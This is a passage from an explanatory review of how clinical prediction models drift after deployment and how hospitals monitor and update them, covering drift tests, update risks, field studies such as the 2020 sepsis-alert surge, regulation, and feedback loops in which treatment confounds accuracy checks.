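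Data detectors remain useful even when outcomes are available, because staff often check only a sample of cases. Kore and colleagues give an example of a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If 8% of alerts are false for men and 20% for women, the sample gives an overall rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's population changes to 90% women, the true rate becomes 18.8%, but a sample with the old proportions will still give 9.2%. A data detector would show that the sample needs to change.

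### Sample size, delay and false alarms

Drift tests can miss real shifts when samples are small. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of male patients, the test never gave a p-value below 0.1 on samples of 500 images. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm once they had replaced 40% of the sample. Collecting 4,000 images takes about a month at the dataset's average rate of about 130 a day, and a small hospital might need most of a year.

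Checks that use outcomes face the same limit. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of general-purpose models for tabular data, calculates that with 1,280 cases, accuracy must fall by more than about 4.8 percentage points for the change to be distinguishable from sampling noise. This kind of threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting a fall half as large would take four times as many cases, or about 5,120.

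A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the hospital in the cumulative-sum example runs a second chart for falls in the alert rate, and weekly rates vary independently with a normal distribution. With a limit of 8, the pair gives a false alarm about once in 168 weeks and takes about eight weeks to detect a lasting change of 2 points. Raising the limit to 10 reduces false alarms to about one in 465 weeks, but detection takes about ten weeks. The higher limit is worthwhile if two more weeks of wrong scores would do little harm.

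Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level, run once a month on separate data, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.4% here, keeps the yearly chance below 5%. However, this correction can prevent a shuffling test from ever raising an alarm. For daily tests the level would be 0.014%, but a test with 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.1%. It would need at least 7,299 shuffles to reach the corrected level.

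Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated tests. Subasri and colleagues used a stricter significance level of 1% to trigger updates, but daily tests at that level would still give five or six false alarms over their 18 months if nothing had changed. Their 14-day windows moved forward one day at a time, so successive tests shared most of their data and false alarms would tend to occur on consecutive days.

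Sequential methods limit false alarms over the whole monitoring period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's average error since monitoring began, with this limit guaranteed. This average responds slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 10% for 100 weeks and then doubles, the running average is only 10.9% ten weeks later.

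### Models built to last

Developers can also try to build a model whose performance declines slowly, rather than wait for an alarm. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ADAPT, which assumes that future data will resemble some mixture of past and present data.

1. Researchers fit a separate regression model to each past period and to the current one.
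2. They consider weighted mixtures of these models and keep those that still predict reasonably well on current patients set aside for the purpose. If a predictor's coefficient was 0.2 in 2010, 0.6 in 2015 and 1.0 now, the mixtures range from 0.2 to 1.0, and the current data might rule out everything below 0.5.
3. They choose the model whose worst error across the remaining possibilities is smallest.

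The method needs only the coefficients of the old models, not the old patient records. It does need current patients with known outcomes.

In simulations with 15 periods and a sudden change at the eighth, ADAPT had the highest worst-case AUROC in later periods. But the simulated coefficients evolved as mixtures of earlier ones plus random shocks, which closely matches ADAPT's assumption.

The test on real records is more informative. Xiong and colleagues predicted suicide attempts within a year among patients with mental-health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham and also tested the models at Duke University's health system. The table compares ADAPT with four alternatives. "All years pooled" fits one model to all the data so far. TransGLM pulls the current model towards similar past ones. Maximin guards against the worst case over all past periods without first discarding outdated models.

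| Method | AUROC, same year, Mass General Brigham | AUROC on 2020 data, Mass General Brigham | AUROC on 2020 data, Duke | Loss after 8 years, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | Over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.2% |

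The AUROCs are averages over models from different training years. At Mass General Brigham, they were higher on 2020 data than in the same-year tests, which suggests that 2020 was an easier year to predict there. The loss in the last column avoids this problem by comparing an old model with a new one on the same year's patients. It is the difference between their AUROCs divided by the new model's AUROC minus 0.5. If the new model scores 0.90 and the old one 0.88, the loss is 0.02/0.40, or 5%.

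Maximin's performance declined the least over eight years, but its AUROC was the lowest throughout, so a slow decline can be as misleading as a steady score. ADAPT's advantage is more convincing because ADAPT was also the most accurate method at both health systems.

These results concern only ranking. The researchers sampled 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one, which fixed the event rate at about 5% regardless of the true rate. A hospital would have to recalibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities. Xiong and colleagues also say that an unprecedented event, such as another pandemic, would need additional strategies.

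### What an update changes

Updating a model can restore its accuracy, but how much is uncertain. Subasri and colleagues updated their mortality model when the detector raised an alarm, and report that its AUROC was 0.44 higher than a frozen model's during the pandemic. That figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored at most 0.56, yet the original model scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the diagnosis groups they list. Their best update schedule used the latest 60 days of data, and training for longer made the model lose older patterns.

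Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, propose judging each update on accuracy, fairness between groups, stability and abstention, which means withholding a prediction when a patient is unlike those in the training data. They tested the framework on data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes, predicting which weeks would include repeated episodes of very high blood glucose. They split each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four ways of updating a logistic regression.

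| Training data for each update | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Gap in detection rate by sex | Gap by caregiver's education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Latest batch only | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| All past data | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The AUROC and arbitrariness figures come from the analysis by sex. Arbitrariness measures how much refitted models disagree about the same patient, as in the bootstrap studies described earlier. Training on all past data gave both the best accuracy and the least arbitrariness. Bilionis and colleagues write that training on only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but in their table this approach has the smallest gap by sex.

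Abstention generally improved accuracy on the remaining predictions, but the model often withheld predictions for 8.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income ones.

Between consecutive updates, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped, and the overall AUROC did not always reflect these changes. A different choice of model might have led to a much higher flip rate, because models with nearly equal accuracy disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions.

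Any update that makes more yes-or-no predictions correct has to change some patients' outputs. If an old version is right for 800 of 1,000 patients and a new one for 830, at least 30 outputs must change. If 70 change, 50 go from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. Bilionis and colleagues show that updating changed individual outputs while accuracy improved modestly, but they do not report the two kinds of change separately, so their study does not show how many patients got a worse prediction.

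## Observations of systems in clinical use

Experiments on past data can show what a detector would have caught, but not how often frozen models get worse while hospitals are using them. Measuring that takes months of records from running systems, and reports based on such records are rare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) mentions only a few recent reports of monitoring in operation. Interviews are a weaker substitute. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), participants commonly reported drift, but one example was a model that worked for one group of patients and not for others, which is not a change over time.

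### Four frozen systems in one organisation

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A warned ward staff that a patient might need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B warned of sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics. System D used CT and MR images to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time.

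To measure calibration, researchers fit the line

observed log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

to the scores and outcomes. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. The table gives each measure at validation, in the first six months of use and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
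|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In the first six months, the AUROC of Systems A and B fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed nothing. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before discrimination.

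System D is an exception to this pattern. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, a drop at least as hard to attribute to chance as the drop in its slope. In the later period, its AUROC was 0.07 below the validation figure, the largest loss of the four systems, but its slope had fallen the least, so a hospital that monitored only the slope would have ranked System D as the least degraded.

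It is also unclear whether scores became too high or too low, because the paper does not report how the intercept was estimated. If the slope and intercept came from the same fit, a late score of 0.05 from System A meant a true risk of about 8%, and a score of 0.60 meant about 48%. Scores below about 0.22 were then too low, probably including those of most patients, since only about 9% of predictions preceded a transfer to intensive care. But analysts often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1. In that case, an intercept of −0.36 means the scores were too high on average.

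### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa compared the decline in calibration with changes in the patients and in the data supply. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and fields that staff had not yet filled in.

Missing inputs were associated with the decline in calibration slope in all four systems, with standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42. In System A, where the association was strongest, the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs were one standard deviation above average. Late data were also associated with the decline, except in System C. The coefficients for patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was distinguishable from zero.

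Kopanitsa presents these as associations, not causes, and there are good reasons for caution. Quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate even if they are unrelated. A slope that falls every month will correlate with a monthly rise in missing inputs, but also with the total number of staff who have left since the launch. Demographics that barely changed could not have shown a strong association. The four systems also ran in one organisation, so a single change to its records software could have delayed data for several of them at once.

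It is also unclear how missing data would lower the slope. If the software fills a gap with an average value, scores move towards the middle, which tends to push the slope above 1. Out-of-date values could lower the slope, because they add error. The paper does not report how each model handled missing values.

The reported precision is also hard to explain. With 24 monthly observations, a coefficient of −0.42 for an indicator tested alone would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to 0. The reported interval is −0.56 to −0.29. Observations taken more often than monthly could account for the difference, as could a model whose other indicators explained nearly all the remaining variation.

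Kopanitsa argues that missing and late data give early warning of a decline. However, the hypothesis was that these signals would "precede or co-evolve with" the decline, so a signal that changed at the same time would also count as confirmation. The paper reports that the signals generally changed before calibration or at the same time, but it gives no lead time in weeks and no false alarm rate.

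Outsiders cannot easily check these findings, because the systems are anonymous, access to the data is restricted and the study has a single author. Kopanitsa describes the study as a conceptual and methodological contribution, not a definitive evaluation. The decline is better supported than its explanation, because all four systems showed it and longer studies have found similar declines.

### Calibration over a decade

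The nine-year kidney-injury study mentioned earlier is one of these. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. As in the replay studies, clinicians never saw the models' scores.

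All seven models for predicting kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients but increasingly overstated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUROC stayed at about 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would overstate the risk by about a quarter. The patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which may have raised the predictions while the true rate fell.

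The overprediction grew in the regression models but stayed small in the machine-learning models. Davis and colleagues linked it strongly to the change in the rate of kidney injury, whereas Kopanitsa found only a modest association with the outcome rate in two systems and none in the others. The two findings are compatible because the outcome rate fell by a fifth in the veterans' hospitals but stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in System A, so it could not explain much there.

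EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

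*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) describes a simple measure that exposes this fault, the ratio of observed to expected events. For EuroSCORE, the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The error matters if anyone uses the model to compare hospitals, because a unit with typical patients and a 5% death rate in 2011 would have looked better than expected, although its rate was well above average.

Worse calibration does not always lead to worse decisions, because an error changes a decision only if it moves a score across the decision threshold. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models remained as useful in a decision-curve analysis, which weighs correct alerts against false ones at different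 thresholds.

### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

Within weeks, the first wave of COVID-19 changed how often the Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert had gone from 9% to 21%.

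Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which explains part of the increase in the share of patients with alerts. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The cancellations do not explain the additional 410 alerts a day.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had once suggested a bacterial infection now often meant COVID-19. The letter is a first-hand account but not an independent one, because a co-author chaired the committee that made the decision. It gives no accuracy figures.

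Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy either. They note that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share of patients with alerts even if the model was working as before. An invented example for 10,000 patients shows why counting alerts is not enough to determine whether the model still worked as before.

| | Before | After, if patients are sicker | After, if the model makes more errors |
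|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 425 | 1,700 | 425 |
| False alerts | 475 | 400 | 1,675 |
| All alerts | 900 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 81% | 20% |

In the second column, the model still catches 85% of sepsis cases and flags 5% of other patients. In the third, it flags almost 18% of patients without sepsis. Both columns total 2,100 alerts, but a doctor could tell them apart by reviewing 100 randomly chosen alerts, since about 81 would be correct in the second column and about 20 in the third.

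Some alerts may have been correct but unhelpful. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, but antibiotics do not work against viruses, and as Wong, Cao and colleagues point out, many hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection.

Michigan did not need to identify the cause before pausing the alerts. Karandeep Singh, an author of both papers, says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". But the cause would have affected what to do next, because sicker patients require more staff, while a faulty model requires retraining or a different threshold.

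### What staff can watch before outcomes arrive

Missing inputs, late data, the distribution of scores and the number of alerts are visible as soon as a model runs. Some software also logs when staff acknowledge or override an alert, and an eye-screening programme can track how many photographs are too poor to grade. The AUROC, calibration and positive predictive value can't be calculated until labels, the records of which patients had the event, are available. Kopanitsa reports how long labels typically take to arrive for each of the four systems.

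| System | Outcome | Wait for the label | Predictions | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 1,240,000 | 105,000 |
| B | Diagnosis of sepsis | 3–14 days | 410,000 | 26,000 |
| C | Confirmed diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 96,000 | 74,000 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 7–30 days | 68,000 | 55,000 |

At its average rate, System C would produce another 7,000 to 10,000 outputs during an eight-week wait.

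Analysing the earliest labels for System D could be seriously misleading, because staff can record an adverse outcome on day 7 but cannot confirm until day 30 that a patient has avoided one. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans on the same day and 120 have an adverse outcome within 30 days, half of them in the first week. An analyst who checks after a week and assumes the other 940 patients will have no adverse outcome gets a rate of 6%, so a model that correctly predicts 12% appears to predict twice the true risk. The comparison is fair only once 30 days have passed for every patient.

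Waiting for outcomes is a bigger constraint here than collecting enough patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. About two to three weeks of System D's patients would include 200 adverse outcomes, but the last labels would take another month to arrive.

Kopanitsa proposes using missing and late data to trigger an investigation, and outcomes to confirm the problem later. This is sensible even without proof that missing data cause poor calibration, because a laboratory feed that has stopped needs repair anyway. But monitoring missing and late data cannot replace checking outcomes. When the hospital in the earlier example opened more intensive-care beds, the model missed more events even though its inputs stayed the same.

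A model can stay accurate but stop helping patients, for instance because staff no longer act on its alerts. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, distinguish performance monitoring, which covers measures such as calibration and the number of alerts, from clinical impact monitoring, which follows outcomes such as deaths and length of stay. These outcomes often take longer to appear, though, and without a comparison group they cannot show that the model caused a change.

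### What regulators ask for

According to Fosset and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects continuous local monitoring of AI devices after they reach the market. It also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one.

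Such a plan covers only deliberate changes to a model. Kopanitsa's four systems got worse without any such change, so a hospital in that position would have to rely on the monitoring.

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on their performance after sale. Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

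In England, two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a log of hazards, a written safety case and monitoring after deployment. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025), an independent researcher, interprets the standards as suited to software that always gives the same output for the same input, and argues that they do not define what evidence about model drift a safety case should contain.

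None of these rules appears to require a specific test of temporal coherence or causal plausibility. Article 15 comes closest to covering temporal coherence, but it doesn't limit how much one patient's score may change overnight. A manufacturer could report the same AUROC each year even if the score's alerts switched on and off every hour. Article 13 comes closest to covering causal plausibility, since it requires providers to give hospitals information about how a system works. That information might reveal that a sepsis score depends on orders for blood cultures, but the hospital would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

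## How treatment and changing patients confound the monitoring of a model

A successful treatment can make a correct model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of septic shock without treatment. Clinicians treat all 100, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients develop septic shock. Anyone who compares the 40 predicted cases with the 20 observed ones would conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk.

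If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the next 100 similar patients get a score of 20%. That is below the hospital's treatment threshold of 30%, so clinicians leave them untreated and 40 have the event. Retraining on those outcomes raises the score to 40% again. The score keeps alternating, and in every second round 20 patients have an event that treatment would have prevented.

Some accuracy measures even improve when the treatment works. In the first round, the Brier score, where lower is better, falls from the 0.24 expected without treatment to 0.20 because rarer events are easier to predict. Yet the model's predicted risks are now twice the observed rate.

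### Which risk the monitoring checks

An *estimand* is the quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate. The example has two estimands. The risk without treatment, P(y | x, do(no treatment)), is 40%, and the risk under current care is 20%. The outcomes of treated patients directly show only the risk under current care.

Which risk matters depends on how the hospital uses the score. A hospital should use the risk under current care to predict how many intensive-care beds it will need, and lowering the score to 20% would be right for that purpose. If it uses the score to decide whom to treat, it needs the risk without treatment or, better still, an estimate of how much treatment would change the risk.

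A model trained on hospital records usually estimates neither the risk without treatment nor the risk with it, because its scores reflect the care that earlier patients received. Suppose an event occurs in 40% of patients without treatment and 20% with it. If doctors had already been treating half of these patients at random, the records would show an event rate of 30%, and the model would predict the same. After launch, with everyone treated, the rate would fall to 20%. A monitoring report therefore has to state which risk it compares with the outcomes, and what care patients received in the training data.

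The choice also affects which changes in one patient's score are coherent. If a nurse starts an effective treatment at 22:00, a score for risk under current care may properly fall overnight. A score for risk without treatment should not fall for that reason, although the decision to treat may show that the doctor is worried.

### Better ranking and worse outcomes

Measured discrimination can be misleadingly high or low. Suppose the hospital also has 100 patients with a 20% risk, whom it never treats. Before the model, the two groups had event rates of 40% and 20%, and the AUROC was 0.62. Once clinicians treat the high-risk group, both groups have a rate of 20% and the AUROC is 0.50. The model appears useless because clinicians used its predictions to treat high-risk patients effectively.

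The opposite case is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped. The table adds invented figures to this example.

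| Tumour growth | Patients | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Fast | 500 | 200 | 100 |

The new policy causes 100 additional deaths within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and the policy widened the gap between their outcomes and those of other patients.

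Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simplified setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
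| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The table does not cover most hospitals, however, because doctors there were already treating some patients and not others, a case the researchers leave to future work. The table is useful mainly for showing that a rise or fall in AUROC cannot be interpreted without knowing how treatment changed.

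They also prove that if a model stays calibrated after it changes who gets treated, the treatment made no difference to the patients concerned. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive. Only 20% did, so a calibration check would have detected the problem. If a model was calibrated under the old care, the gap between predicted and observed outcomes measures how much outcomes have changed, and its direction shows whether they improved.

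That inference has two weak points. Other changes since the launch, such as a new drug, can cause the same gap. Gains and losses can also cancel out. For example, if treatment lowered the risk to 30% for half of the patients in a score group with a 40% risk and raised it to 50% for the rest, the group would still look calibrated.

### Retraining on outcomes that the model changed

Retraining turns a misleading comparison into a feedback loop, because the model's outputs influence the data used to train its next version. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). In a negative loop, treatment prevents the predicted event and the model seems to overstate risk, as in the septic shock example. In a positive loop, the response to a prediction causes the predicted event.

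Their example of a positive loop concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted survival of 9%, does not get ECMO and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such cases, the prediction falls to 0%. Even if ECMO has improved, the records cannot show the improvement, because no such patient received ECMO.

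Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a positive feedback loop with 31,269 intensive-care records. They assumed that a patient whom the model wrongly expects to die may get palliative care instead of treatment, and then does die, which makes the prediction look correct. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would die under normal care, and the model flags 70 of those and 180 of the other 900. If doctors trust every flag and the 180 die too, all 250 flagged patients die. The positive predictive value rises from 28% to 100%, and the share of deaths that the model flagged rises from 70% to 89%.

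The researchers started with a logistic regression that had a false positive rate of 20% and retrained it repeatedly. At each update they reset the alert threshold to restore the 20% rate, but they did so using data that included the false deaths. On patients whose outcomes the simulation had not altered, the false positive rate kept rising while the AUROC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the threshold shifted so that it flagged more patients who would have survived.

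Their simulation also shows why retraining on recent data is risky. It can be the best approach for ordinary drift, and the Toronto mortality model described earlier did best with its latest 60 days of data. But with a feedback loop, retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods, because the model had influenced the recent outcomes. A random forest trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one updated on outcomes altered by the loop, though worse than one updated on outcomes the loop had not altered.

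Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and few false alarms in a real hospital would kill the patient. When they assumed that clinicians sometimes overruled the model, the false positive rate rose more slowly. They suggest watching for an increase in the share of recorded events that the model had flagged, which rose from 70% to 89% in the example. Such an improvement after launch should prompt an investigation, although it could also mean that patients' illnesses have become easier to recognise.

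In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate mainly the negative loop. They divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and assumed that clinicians saved a certain share of the patients it correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered outcomes. When clinicians saved only 5% of these patients, one round of retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity, the share of survivors without an alert, fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

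The effect is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also assumes that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk die of neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, the model flags 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. At a specificity of 0.44, about 396 of the other 900 patients get no alert, and about four of them die of neglect. These extra deaths have low scores, so catching 90% of all deaths requires a lower threshold and many more false alerts. It is unclear from the paper whether the comparison model also had such deaths. If it didn't, neglect could account for much of the decline.

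One model's success can also affect another model's data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that prevented kidney injury, and so prevented some later deaths. They then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death. Prevention removed 18 of the 1,074 deaths from the training data at the 5% rate and 185 at the 50% rate. The new model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to no lower than 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5% rate and 0.54 at the 50% rate. Checking only the new model's own history would not reveal that the first model had caused the decline.

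Treatment can also make another model's current predictions out of date. When a kidney-injury warning leads a doctor to give fluids, a mortality score from an hour earlier is based on the patient's condition before treatment. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating all of a patient's scores after any change in treatment.

### Remedies and their costs

*Withholding the score from a random share of patients* gives the cleanest comparison. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients like those in the septic shock example and hides the score for 100 of them. If doctors treat only when they see the score, about 40% of the 100 have the event, compared with 20% of the other 900. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% rate runs from about 30% to 50%, which is enough to show that the lower rate among the 900 came from acting on the score. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points either way would require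 hiding the score for about 1,500 patients.

The method assumes that doctors treat patients without a score as they did before the model was introduced, but doctors may have changed how they treat these patients after learning from other patients' scores. The method also measures the risk without the model's influence, which equals the risk without treatment only if doctors would have treated nobody anyway.

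Withholding scores is ethically troubling because, in the example, hiding 100 of them leads to about 20 preventable events. It is easiest to defend at launch, when nobody knows whether the score helps, and hardest once a trial has shown a benefit. Adam and colleagues object to a related proposal, randomising the decisions themselves, because clinicians would lose trust in a system that treated two similar patients differently.

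A hospital can instead randomise whole wards or teams, which reduces the chance that one doctor sees both kinds of patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a model is safe to use. Fosset and colleagues describe a stepped-wedge version, in which every site starts without the model and switches to it at a random time. But trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may need retesting by the end.

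*Modelling the treatment* avoids withholding anything. If a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, the expected number of events among 100 treated patients is 100 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 20, and the model passes. This assumes that the treatment works as well in the hospital as it did in the trial. Outcomes in treated patients cannot test that assumption, because a true risk of 30% and a treatment that removes a third of it would also give 20 events. In that case the model would overstate the untreated risk, and the check would miss it.

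Vaid and colleagues tried a simpler version, adding an input that records whether anyone had acted on an earlier prediction. Their models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. They also tried retraining without the patients whose predictions had been acted on, which helped but did not fully restore performance. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, leaving out every flagged patient worked almost as well as removing only the false deaths. The difference makes sense because their loop altered only the outcomes of flagged patients. Both exclusions leave the retrained model with no recent data on the high-risk patients it most needs to identify.

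*Surrogate outcomes* are findings that stand in for the event, preferably ones that appear before treatment can have an effect. For example, a blood culture drawn before the first antibiotic dose shows whether the patient had a bloodstream infection, even if treatment then prevents septic shock. But the surrogate has to be closely linked to the event, and many patients with sepsis have negative cultures. Alerts can also determine who gets tested. If doctors draw cultures mainly from patients the model flags, they will find infections mainly in those patients, and the model will seem more accurate than it is.

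Some evaluations count the start of treatment as the event. In the septic shock example, that would record 100 events in 100 patients, although only 40 would have had septic shock without treatment. Every alert a doctor acts on would also count as correct, which creates a positive feedback loop.

*Counterfactual estimates* use untreated patients to work out what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment. Suppose 200 patients each have a score of 40%. Half have severe illness and an untreated risk of 60%, and the other half have mild illness and an untreated risk of 20%. Doctors treat 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones.

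| | Untreated patients | Events among them | Chance of being untreated | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 12 | 0.20 | 5 | 60 |
| Mild | 80 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20 |

The score of 40% was right, even though the 100 untreated patients had only 28 events. Most of them had mild illness, so their event rate was lower than it would have been if all the patients had gone untreated. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each untreated patient 1/p times, where p is the chance that a patient of that kind goes untreated. The weighted total is 80 events in 200 patients, or 40%.

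Like the earlier calculation for intensive care, this method works only if the record covers everything that affected both treatment and outcome. It also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If doctors had treated 98 of the 100 severe cases, the other two would each count 50 times, and one event more or less would change the estimate by 25 percentage points. If they had treated all 100, no estimate would be possible. This happens when doctors always act on an alert, so the method works worst where staff follow the model most closely.

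Repeated scoring adds a further difficulty because an alert leads to treatment, treatment changes the blood pressure, and the new blood pressure affects the next score and the next decision. Fosset and colleagues explain that ordinary regression gives biased results if it adjusts for measurements taken after treatment. They recommend marginal structural models, which apply weights like those in the table at each decision. The assumptions then have to hold every time, and staffing the analysis adds to the cost.

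All four remedies need a record of who saw the score and what they did. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start collecting it immediately, because it is hard to reconstruct later.

### Dividing a fall in performance

Patients also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. When a model's performance falls, statisticians can divide the fall into a part due to a change in the mix of patients, P(x), and a part due to a change in how inputs relate to the outcome, P(y|x).

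| | Share of patients before | Error rate before | Share of patients after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
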